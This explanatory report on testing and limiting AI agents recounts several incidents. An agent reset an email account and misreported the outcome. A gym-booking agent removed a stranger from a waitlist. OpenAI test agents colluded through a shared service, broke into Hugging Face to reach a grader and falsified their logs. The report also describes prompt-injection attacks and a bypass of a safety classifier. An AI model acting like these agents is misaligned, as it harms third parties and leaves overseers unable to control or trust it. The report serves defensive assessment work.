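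The reset wiped Ash's local email setup, so the agent could no longer use its mail. Ash claimed that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's servers, where Ash's owner, Chris, found it through the provider's website. Chris had to reinstall the setup by hand. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have asked Natalie to change the password instead.

Ash asked for approval before acting, but it asked Natalie, who had nothing to lose from the reset. Chris, who did have something to lose, never heard about it beforehand. A test of whether an agent seeks approval should therefore also check whose approval it accepts. Natalie was probing for weaknesses, but an ordinary contact who regretted sending an email could have made the same request.

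The next day Chris told Ash to post a summary of events, and Ash wrote that "Nuclear options work". An owner who relied on the agent's account would have kept thinking the email was gone. Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which agents said they had succeeded but the state of the system contradicted them.

### A place on a gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man named Andrew who had set up OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book gym classes. The agent found that it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the first person's place on the list as a test, and that Andrew was now third.

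Accounts differ on whether Andrew prompted this. In the ABC passage quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), Andrew asks first and the agent then reports the removal. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports, citing the ABC, that the cancellation came before the question. Both could be true if the agent acted first and mentioned it only when Andrew asked. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argues that Andrew invited the outcome by asking for a move that no legitimate feature offered. If the cancellation came first, that argument fails, because Andrew had not yet asked for anything that required it. A log showing the time of each request to the gym's system would settle which came first.

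In either order, Andrew had not approved removing another customer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the case to illustrate specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent.

Andrew told the agent to restore the customer's place on the waiting list, but it couldn't, so the customer would have to rejoin at the back. The gym's software checked permissions when someone made a booking or joined a waiting list, but not when someone cancelled. This was an ordinary software flaw that a careless person could also have exploited. The agent caused harm by testing it on a real customer's place.

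Unlike Ash, this agent accurately reported what it had done, which is the only reason Andrew found out. At Andrew's request, it also drafted an email telling the software provider about the flaw, and it waited for approval before sending it. But it had not asked before removing a stranger from a list, so an assessor who tested only its handling of email would have overestimated its caution.

### An outage at OpenAI

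The best-documented enterprise case happened inside OpenAI in July 2026, when agents caused an outage and then broke into another company's systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of it. OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes with no internet access. It gave them access to Artifactory, a shared service that stores software packages, so that they could install software. In May and June, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in Artifactory. They also found a way to make it fetch pages from the internet for them.

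On 4 July, they generated so much activity that the service became unavailable. Security staff opened an investigation the next day. They blocked one route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests.

OpenAI does not dispute that its agents caused the outage, but it could have learnt more from it. In late May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The repair fixed the service but did not change how the agents behaved, and within days they were exchanging messages again. Any company whose agent brings down a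 database could make the same mistake if it only restarts the database and closes the ticket.

### From a test to a break-in

The tests that OpenAI restarted included ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement on 21 July. The agents also ran without the system prompt, harness and automatic review of actions that protect OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI did not apply its monitoring of the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) either.

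Three researchers from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly by having AI read them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

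Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 (22%), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help in the rebuilt service, and other agents found it and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the weakness. But some had read the published paper on the test and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended method. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

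The agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials that people had left exposed online for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The next day, agents used stolen access and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 took part. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests never joined the message board, but of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% participated.

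Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. It disclosed the break-in three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what its agents had been doing.

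#### What the agents were after

OpenAI's July statement described models trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR's later analysis found that most were seeking information about the grader. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not check these labels closely and considers the two motives hard to separate. The difference still matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

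The agents often noted in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation, much as Ash had treated Natalie's message. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person. None did, and one reasoned that there was no user to notify.

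In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents also falsified their own records, so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the grader, not people. Even so, these cases show that a log is poor evidence of what an agent did if the agent can alter it.

METR's counts are approximate. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and what happened after 13 July.

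### How much carries over to ordinary use

Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cautioned that the test "does not reflect normal deployment conditions". OpenAI's later measurements support this, showing that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. The incident therefore does not show how often a purchasing agent would break into a supplier's systems.

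The hundredfold figure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much misbehaviour remains. If 10% of agents had misbehaved in the test (an invented figure), one in 1,000 would still do so with the usual protections, and a large company may run thousands of tasks a day. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied this incident and used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so they might do worse against something new.

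Most of the conditions behind the incident also occur in ordinary workplaces. Employees set tasks that turn out to be impossible, leave credentials in shared files and connect several agents to one service. The gym agent overstepped while using a commercial model for an everyday errand. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, so OpenAI's tests aren't the only ones to show the problem.

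### Why agents do this

Poor judgement explains Ash's reset fairly well. Natalie's request was clear and a new password would have solved the problem, but Ash chose the most drastic option available. Missing information may also have contributed, since Ash gave no sign of considering that the provider kept its own copy.

Missing information explains less of what happened at OpenAI. The agents carried on after they had the flags because they were wrong about the grader. But their instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness, and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. This is also a reason to doubt a remedy suggested after the gym case. Graham Barlow of TechRadar now ends every prompt with an instruction to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. The instruction is easy to add and may prevent honest mistakes,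 but users can't rely on it when the agent has a strong reason to ignore it.

Training that rewards high scores is the best-supported explanation for the July incident. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and grading code during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common, which OpenAI attributes to training on tasks where agents are supposed to cooperate. This evidence comes from the developer, and it does not show that different rewards would have prevented the behaviour.

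The way the agents treated each other is some evidence that they had goals of their own. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do. But OpenAI had trained them to work together in some settings, and they may have taken each other's requests as instructions. The information was also mostly meant to help agents pass the test. Nothing in these cases shows an agent pursuing an aim unrelated to any assigned task, although METR did not investigate whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

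Experiments could distinguish between these explanations better than further reading of the transcripts, because a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its action.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement | Make the agent list the consequences of each option before it acts | It chooses a milder option with the same facts |
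| Missing information | Supply the missing fact, such as where the provider stores email | The harmful action stops |
| Training that rewards scores | Train a second copy of the model without rewarding cheats | The second copy crosses far fewer boundaries |
| Goals of the agent's own | Give it unrelated tasks in which pursuing the suspected goal lowers its score | It pursues the same goal anyway |

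An owner can make the first two changes, but only a developer can compare training runs. According to The Decoder, METR therefore wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular runs and whether it emerged suddenly. The public record of the gym case consists mainly of the agent's messages to Andrew, which isn't enough to say with confidence which of these explanations applies.

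### Rehearsing what can't be undone

The gym agent apologised and told Andrew that it should have run a simulated test instead of a live one, according to 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), a Chinese report of the ABC's story. The owner can arrange such a test in advance, using a copy of the system or an account with invented data. The tester works through the list of actions that change something, has the agent perform each one, and then tries to reverse it.

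Testers should examine how an action is reversed as closely as the action itself, because the two may require different permissions. Cancelling a place at the gym needed no permission, but restoring it needed the other customer's login. At the workshop, the agent might be able to cancel a timber order in a second, but reinstating it could mean losing the delivery slot and paying a new price. The tester should record who can reverse each action, how long it takes and what remains lost afterwards. If nobody can reverse an action, the agent shouldn't be able to take it alone.

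If a system has no test version, the owner can have the agent write out the exact change it intends to make, including every record affected, and compare this with the request. If the request was to tidy a mailbox and the plan includes resetting the account, the owner can catch the problem before the agent does any damage.

### Checking the report against the system

Chris discovered Ash's mistake by looking at the mailbox on the provider's website, which did not depend on Ash. Testers can verify other tasks the same way. If an agent reports paying an invoice, the tester checks the bank's records. If it reports deleting a customer's data, the tester searches every place that held a copy, including backups and synchronised folders.

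The tester should record the state of the system before and after the task and account for every difference, because checking only the requested change can miss other damage. An agent could delete the right file and three others, then truthfully report that it deleted the right one. Comparing the two states would catch both Ash's missing email setup and the email that remained.

The records should come from the connected service, or from a location the agent can't write to. The falsified commands at OpenAI give an assessor good reason not to accept a transcript stored on the agent's own machine as proof. The agent's answer when asked whether it finished is even weaker evidence, since it may repeat the original error.

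### Putting obstacles in the way

An agent that behaves well when everything works may behave differently when it gets stuck. Ash had no deletion tool, and most of the agents at OpenAI that asked each other for help had tasks they couldn't solve. A tester can create similar obstacles, using invented data on a system that can't reach other people's systems.

| Obstacle | Acceptable response | Failure |
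|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the tool it needs | It explains what it can't do | It deletes or resets something larger |
| The task has no solution | It stops and gives the reason | It invents a result or takes growing risks |
| A file contains someone else's password | It leaves the password alone and tells the owner | It logs in |
| The software lets it change another person's record | It reports the flaw | It tries the flaw on a real record |
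| Someone other than the owner urges it on | It asks the owner | It treats the urging as approval |

The agent needs an acceptable way to stop, such as a command that pauses the task and notifies a person. Without one, the test can't distinguish an agent that wouldn't stop from one that had no way to ask for help. OpenAI is now changing its training to reward models that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. An obstacle test would show whether such training carries over to the owner's tasks.

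Short tests can miss the problem. OpenAI found that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning drove the incident, and some pursued riskier strategies the longer they worked. The test should therefore run as long as the agent would be allowed to run in real use, with the same model, harness and permissions. Agents that will share a service should also share it in the test.

The tester should also repeat each obstacle, because the same agent may stop at it one day and bypass it the next. Thirty clean runs are reassuring, but the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the same rule of three that applied to Anthropic's 720 attack attempts. Thirty runs may be enough for an action that would lose the workshop an afternoon, but if the action could erase its customer records, the owner would do better to remove the permission.

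## Choosing limits and testing them

Removing a permission is the strongest limit an owner can set, because it holds regardless of the model's input or output. Weaker limits let the agent do more, but they are less reliable. The table lists limits from strongest to weakest.

| Limit | Threats it covers | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a capability | All five classes, for any harm that needs the capability | The jobs that need it | Another tool provides the same capability |
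| Confine the agent | Mainly misused authority, malicious add-ons and harm with no attacker | Set-up work, and services the agent can no longer reach | An approved address or a shared service leads outside |
| Separate planning from reading | Outside text taken as instruction, including text that other agents relay | More computing, and tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | False data passes through a correct plan |
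| Require approval | Any harmful action that a person sees first | Delay and attention | People approve out of habit |
| Trained resistance and detectors | Mainly outside text; some poisoned notes and reckless actions | False alarms and extra computing | An attacker keeps trying until something works |

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, which ordinary software enforces the same way every time, from probabilistic controls such as classifiers, which only lower an attacker's chance of success. The controls in the first three rows are mostly deterministic. For example, a mail service will refuse to send a message if the agent's token lacks permission to send, however an attacker words an email to the agent.

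### Removing and confining

An agent can regain a removed capability through another tool. Google's coding tool Antigravity refused by default to open certain files, including one that held cloud access keys. Willison describes how, when the security company PromptArmor attacked it through a poisoned web page, the model read the file from the command line instead. An assessor should therefore test whether the agent can get the data by any route, not only whether one tool refuses.

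Confinement accepts that something will go wrong and limits how far the damage spreads. An isolated machine keeps a malicious add-on or a destructive command away from the owner's other files. A restricted network lets the agent contact only approved addresses, but such lists often contain an address that an attacker can use too:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor showed that an injected instruction could upload the user's files there under the attacker's account.
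- Antigravity's default list included a public site where anyone can record incoming requests.
- Salesforce's Agentforce still trusted a web domain that had expired, so researchers registered it and received the data.

The assessor should check who can read the data sent to each address on the list. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available for personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests without relying on a model's judgement. It doesn't stop hostile text from reaching ChatGPT or distorting an answer. It also removes some functions, so OpenAI's head of security recommends it for people at higher risk.

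Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do inside the services it is allowed to reach. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when a job ends, and separate credentials, issued when needed, for high-impact actions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that expiring credentials suit recurring work badly. An agent that updates a calendar every morning, for example, needs its access renewed every morning. For coding agents, Willison suggests keys to test accounts with strict spending limits, which cap the loss if an attacker steals the keys.

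### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two lets an unsupervised agent have at most two of three properties in a session: exposure to untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve the agent's actions. Meta describes three hypothetical agents that satisfy the rule in different ways.

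| Agent | What it keeps | What the design restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the user's private details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the assistant opens only addresses that trusted sources supply |
| Research assistant | Web pages and free use of outside sites | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent gets little private data |
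| Internal coding agent | Company systems and the power to change them | The agent reads only material whose authors the company trusts |

An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it reaches internal systems. The web text is still in its context, so a hostile page could corrupt those systems if the agent can change them. An assessor should check that the agent loses that ability too.

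The rule is easy to apply and catches many bad designs early, but it covers only the worst results of prompt injection. Meta says the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer. The rule also counts properties within a single session, so it can miss outside text that arrives through saved notes. Meta concedes that supervision is poorly suited to agents that work in the background, such as Dots.

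### How CaMeL handles one email

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent use private data and outside text in the same task but keeps the outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. If the furniture workshop's owner asks the agent to email Priya, a colleague, the new delivery date from the timber merchant's latest message, the model that chooses the actions doesn't see that message.

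1. A planning model receives the owner's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program: fetch the merchant's latest email, extract the date, send the date to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email, stores the text as a value, and labels the value with its source and with who may read it. The planning model never sees the text.
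3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date. The interpreter gives the date a label showing that it came from the email.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks the tool, the recipient, the content and their labels against a policy. The policy might allow a date from an outside email in a message to a colleague, but refuse any recipient whose address came from outside text.
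5. Priya's address came from the owner's contacts, so the interpreter sends the message.

If the merchant's email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the order book to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model can't call a tool. The program has no step that forwards anything, so the attacker can at most change the date.

Even when the plan is fixed, the data it uses can be false. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which the second model extracts someone's email address from a channel's messages and the agent then writes to that address. If an attacker posts a false address in the channel, the agent would write to the attacker without any change to the plan, unless a policy blocks recipients taken from untrusted messages. CaMeL's protection against this kind of attack therefore depends on how well someone has written its policies.

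The labels can also be wrong from the start. CaMeL trusts the owner's request, so if the owner pastes a stranger's text into it, the planning model treats that text as an instruction. Owners who tire of refusals may also add exceptions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that systems of this type often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and advises reviewers to examine those relaxations.

The original tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted injections. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many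 output tokens as the undefended agent. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the model is old and the attacks were written in advance.

### What later designs add

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the owner tells the agent to do whatever the accountant's email asks, the necessary steps are in the email, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the design to agents that operate a screen, acknowledges that separating the two models doesn't solve the problem for such tasks. An owner has to refuse them, approve them individually or accept a weaker limit.

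CaMeL checks each action against its policies only when the program reaches that action. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent isolates a machine, and the agent's plan omits that step. CaMeL would refuse at the isolation step, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT checks every possible route through the plan before any tool runs, and sends any route that breaks a rule back to the planning model for repair. It can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as a requirement to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. It deliberately handles loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

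Protection for one agent doesn't automatically extend to several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A hostile instruction in a database record ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

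The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions and can't contain anything that came from a tool. The other carries data with its labels, and the receiving planner can't read that data. In tests on five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeLs and zero with multi-CaMeL.

Usefulness fell more than the 2025 figures suggest. On a second benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, separate CaMeLs lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The drops were smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 points and a further 0.85. One reason is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format.

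Other designs check each tool call without rebuilding the agent. Progent applies rules about which calls are allowed, and its developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues found that it cut the rate from 25.8% to 4.2% on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. An attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but Narisetty and colleagues used one hand-written attack template on a weak model and describe the result as a single small data point. FIDES labels data much as CaMeL does, but its deployed form treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

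### From 60 paths to 16

The personal assistant mapped earlier has five untrusted inputs, three private stores and four outlets, which make 60 possible paths for data theft. Three changes reduce the number to 16. In this example, the assistant keeps the owner's logins in the saved notes.

| Change | Paths left | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove chat messages and file-sharing links as outlets | 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 | The assistant can read chats but not answer them, and the owner shares files by hand |
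| Move web reading to a helper that has no private data and returns only fixed fields, such as a price or a date | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 | Open-ended answers, such as what reviewers dislike about a hotel |
| Remove access to the stored credentials by taking away the saved notes | 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 | Automatic sign-in, and the assistant's memory of the owner's preferences |

Private data can now leave only through email and web requests. Web requests remain a risk because the assistant still tells the helper what to look up, and a search term can contain a secret. A hostile page can also still supply a false price, though it can no longer give instructions to a model that holds private data.

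The count has fallen by nearly three-quarters, but the path that was probably the easiest is still open. A hostile email can make the assistant read the mailbox and email out what it finds. The owner could narrow this path by requiring approval before the assistant writes to anyone who isn't an existing contact.

The assistant also has fewer ways to cause harm that needs no outlet, but this drop is smaller. It began with 20 pairings of an input with a harmful action. Because it has no notes to edit, it now has four inputs and three such actions, which make 12 pairings. An email could still lead it to delete messages, change the calendar or pay for something.

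### What a person's approval is worth

Approval can in principle stop any kind of harm from any cause, but in practice this depends on whether the person reads the request. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

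In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). People caught six that it missed, so adding routine human approval would have raised the total only to 943.

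The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had few consequences, and Anthropic sells the product, so real users may do somewhat better. But many real users weren't checking at all. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had created standing approvals for commands. Without automatic approval, these users' agents would often act with no approval at all.

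Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. It also blocked a mass shutdown that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

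These results reverse the order of the last two rows in the first table, at least for frequent, routine requests. Approval still makes sense for rare and serious decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people were reading the plans. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

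The owner or designer should decide in advance which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against leaving that decision to the agent, and suggests holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Approving requests without reading them can be worse than having no approval step, because it creates what the Frontier Model Forum calls an "illusion of oversight".

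### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A limit that relies on a model has to withstand attackers who know about it. A static test uses attacks written beforehand, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the target responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied adaptive attacks to twelve published defences. Earlier tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of them, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper concludes that static tests alone are not enough to call a defence robust.

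That standard changes how to read Anthropic's test in which all 720 injection attempts failed. The outside testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then ran them on newer ones. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had very few left to block. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what an automatic check can add. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% with automatic review, which OpenAI updated shortly before Anthropic published.

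Within three weeks of that publication, the security researcher Johann Rehberger bypassed auto mode with an attack that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026). Claude Code unpacked a downloaded archive and ran code that looked ordinary but loaded a malicious file from the archive. In a few trials, auto mode then stopped Claude from shutting down the harmful program.

#### Sixteen attackers that share notes

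*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most demanding recent test of trained resistance. In it, 16 AI agents attacked one model in 100 simulated tasks. The attackers worked in eight teams, shared notes and rankings of their best attempts, and could make 320 attempts per task between them. To succeed, they had to make the model call an unrelated tool with the right details. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon.

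| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is harder to attack than the others. It resisted every attack from the three weaker Gemini models at 150 attempts. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that people devised in Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models, but a buyer who saw only that figure would have expected a far better result than 66%.

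The attackers seem to have learned from earlier attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, breaking 13% of tasks in 150 attempts would imply breaking about 26% in 320, but the attackers broke 34%. When they could save successful strategies and reuse them on other tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance after 150 attempts fell from 35% to 5%.

The test overstates the danger to a finished product in some ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' outside defences, and the tools the attackers targeted were mostly harmless, so a model had less reason to be suspicious. A real attacker also rarely gets a score after each attempt, unless practising on a private copy of the product.

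#### What to measure

A test should report how often attacks succeed within one, ten and a hundred attempts. Anthropic reported rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7% rate would have risen to 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The shortfall suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others. An assessor should therefore ask for the measured figures instead of calculating them from the single-attempt rate.

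The same test should also score ordinary work, because an agent that refuses every task would pass a test of security alone. In the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 legitimate tasks with no attack present, possibly because it recognised the benchmark. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) adds a stricter measure, the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. This matters because an attacker still disrupts the business if an invoice agent detects a hostile email and stops all payments.

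After a fix, testers need attacks that the developer has never seen, to tell whether the developer fixed the weakness or only learnt the examples. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, gave Anthropic some successful attacks on auto mode and withheld others. Anthropic's strengthened classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both groups, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

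### Testing several services together

An agent can pass separate tests on email and shared files, then cause harm when it uses both. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such combinations. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the client contact named in a shared document. Someone has tampered with the link between the services, and an internal report leaves the company even though each of the five tool calls is allowed.

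One testing method uses 30 simulated services with 914 tools. An AI tester finds which tools produce something another tool needs, such as a document that a sharing tool can then share. It picks a harmful result, traces a path of tools back from it, and writes an innocent request that could lead an agent along that path. The agent under test receives only the request. When a path causes harm, the tester tries variations with other tools. When the agent gets stuck, the tester fills in the missing step.

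| Model | Harmful scenarios, out of 250 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (7.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 (18.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 (19.6%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 79 (31.6%) |

The rate averaged 19.2% across the four models, compared with 10.5% for the better of two earlier methods. Runs averaged about 23 tool calls and five services. Tests with two or three tools are much easier to set up, but they would have missed many of these failures.

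The tester built every scenario so that harm was possible, and some included planted instructions or poisoned memory, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary requests go wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the scenarios and simulated the services, so its own low score calls for some caution. A scenario counted as harmful only if two other AI models both classified it that way. Counting those that only one classified as harmful would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points, so the rates depend heavily on what counts as harm.

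Checking permissions one call at a time won't catch the leak, because every call passes the check. A label that stays with the report and lists who may read it could stop the final email. CaMeL's labels are therefore useful even without a hostile instruction, provided the policy covers that kind of document.

The workshop's owner can run a smaller version with test accounts for mail, files, calendar and payments. The owner should connect all of them at once, with the same permissions as in real use. The tester starts from the worst results on the list, such as a payment to a stranger, and works backwards to everyday requests that might cause them. Each time the owner connects another service, the tests that involve it need repeating.

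### Logs, revocation and stopping

Some attacks and mistakes will get through, so an owner also needs to notice them and stop the agent. A useful log records who or what prompted each action, the values the agent used and where they came from, which rule or person allowed the action, and what that person saw. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends comparing several independent records. The log will also hold private data and hostile text, so any agent that reads it gains access to that data and takes in untrusted input.

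In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI stated that, for its own agents, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast for a company running thousands of agents, but an agent that calls a tool every two seconds could make another 17 calls in that time, and a single call is enough to make a payment.

The 35 seconds are also counted from when someone gives the order. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems eight days before the security alert that led OpenAI to discover what they were doing. Faster detection would have helped far more than a faster halt. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests software that automatically reduces an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, without waiting for a person. An attacker might trigger this safeguard deliberately to disable the agent, so it works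 best where a pause does little damage.

Stopping the model doesn't stop everything it has started. Background programs, scheduled jobs, sub-agents and queued messages can all carry on. A sensible order is:

1. Cancel the agent's credentials at each connected service. This works even if the halt fails, and it also cuts off programs the agent left running. It may leave a task half done, such as an order that nobody has recorded.
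2. Halt the loop and any sub-agents, and switch off scheduled and event-driven wake-ups.
3. Save the context, memory and logs before anyone restarts or rebuilds the machine.
4. Compare the services' own records with the log, then reverse whatever can be reversed.
5. Restore the agent from a clean copy, with less access than before until someone has found the cause.

Short-lived credentials matter most in the first step, because some services keep accepting an access token until it expires, even after the owner has cancelled the connection. An intruder can then keep using a one-hour token for up to an hour, compared with up to five minutes for a five-minute token.

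The owner should rehearse the whole shutdown sequence with test accounts while the agent is in the middle of a long task, and record the time between the order to stop and the last change in any connected service. If that takes ten minutes and the agent can empty an account in one, the account needs a spending limit that doesn't depend on anyone stopping the agent.

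## Deciding how much autonomy to grant

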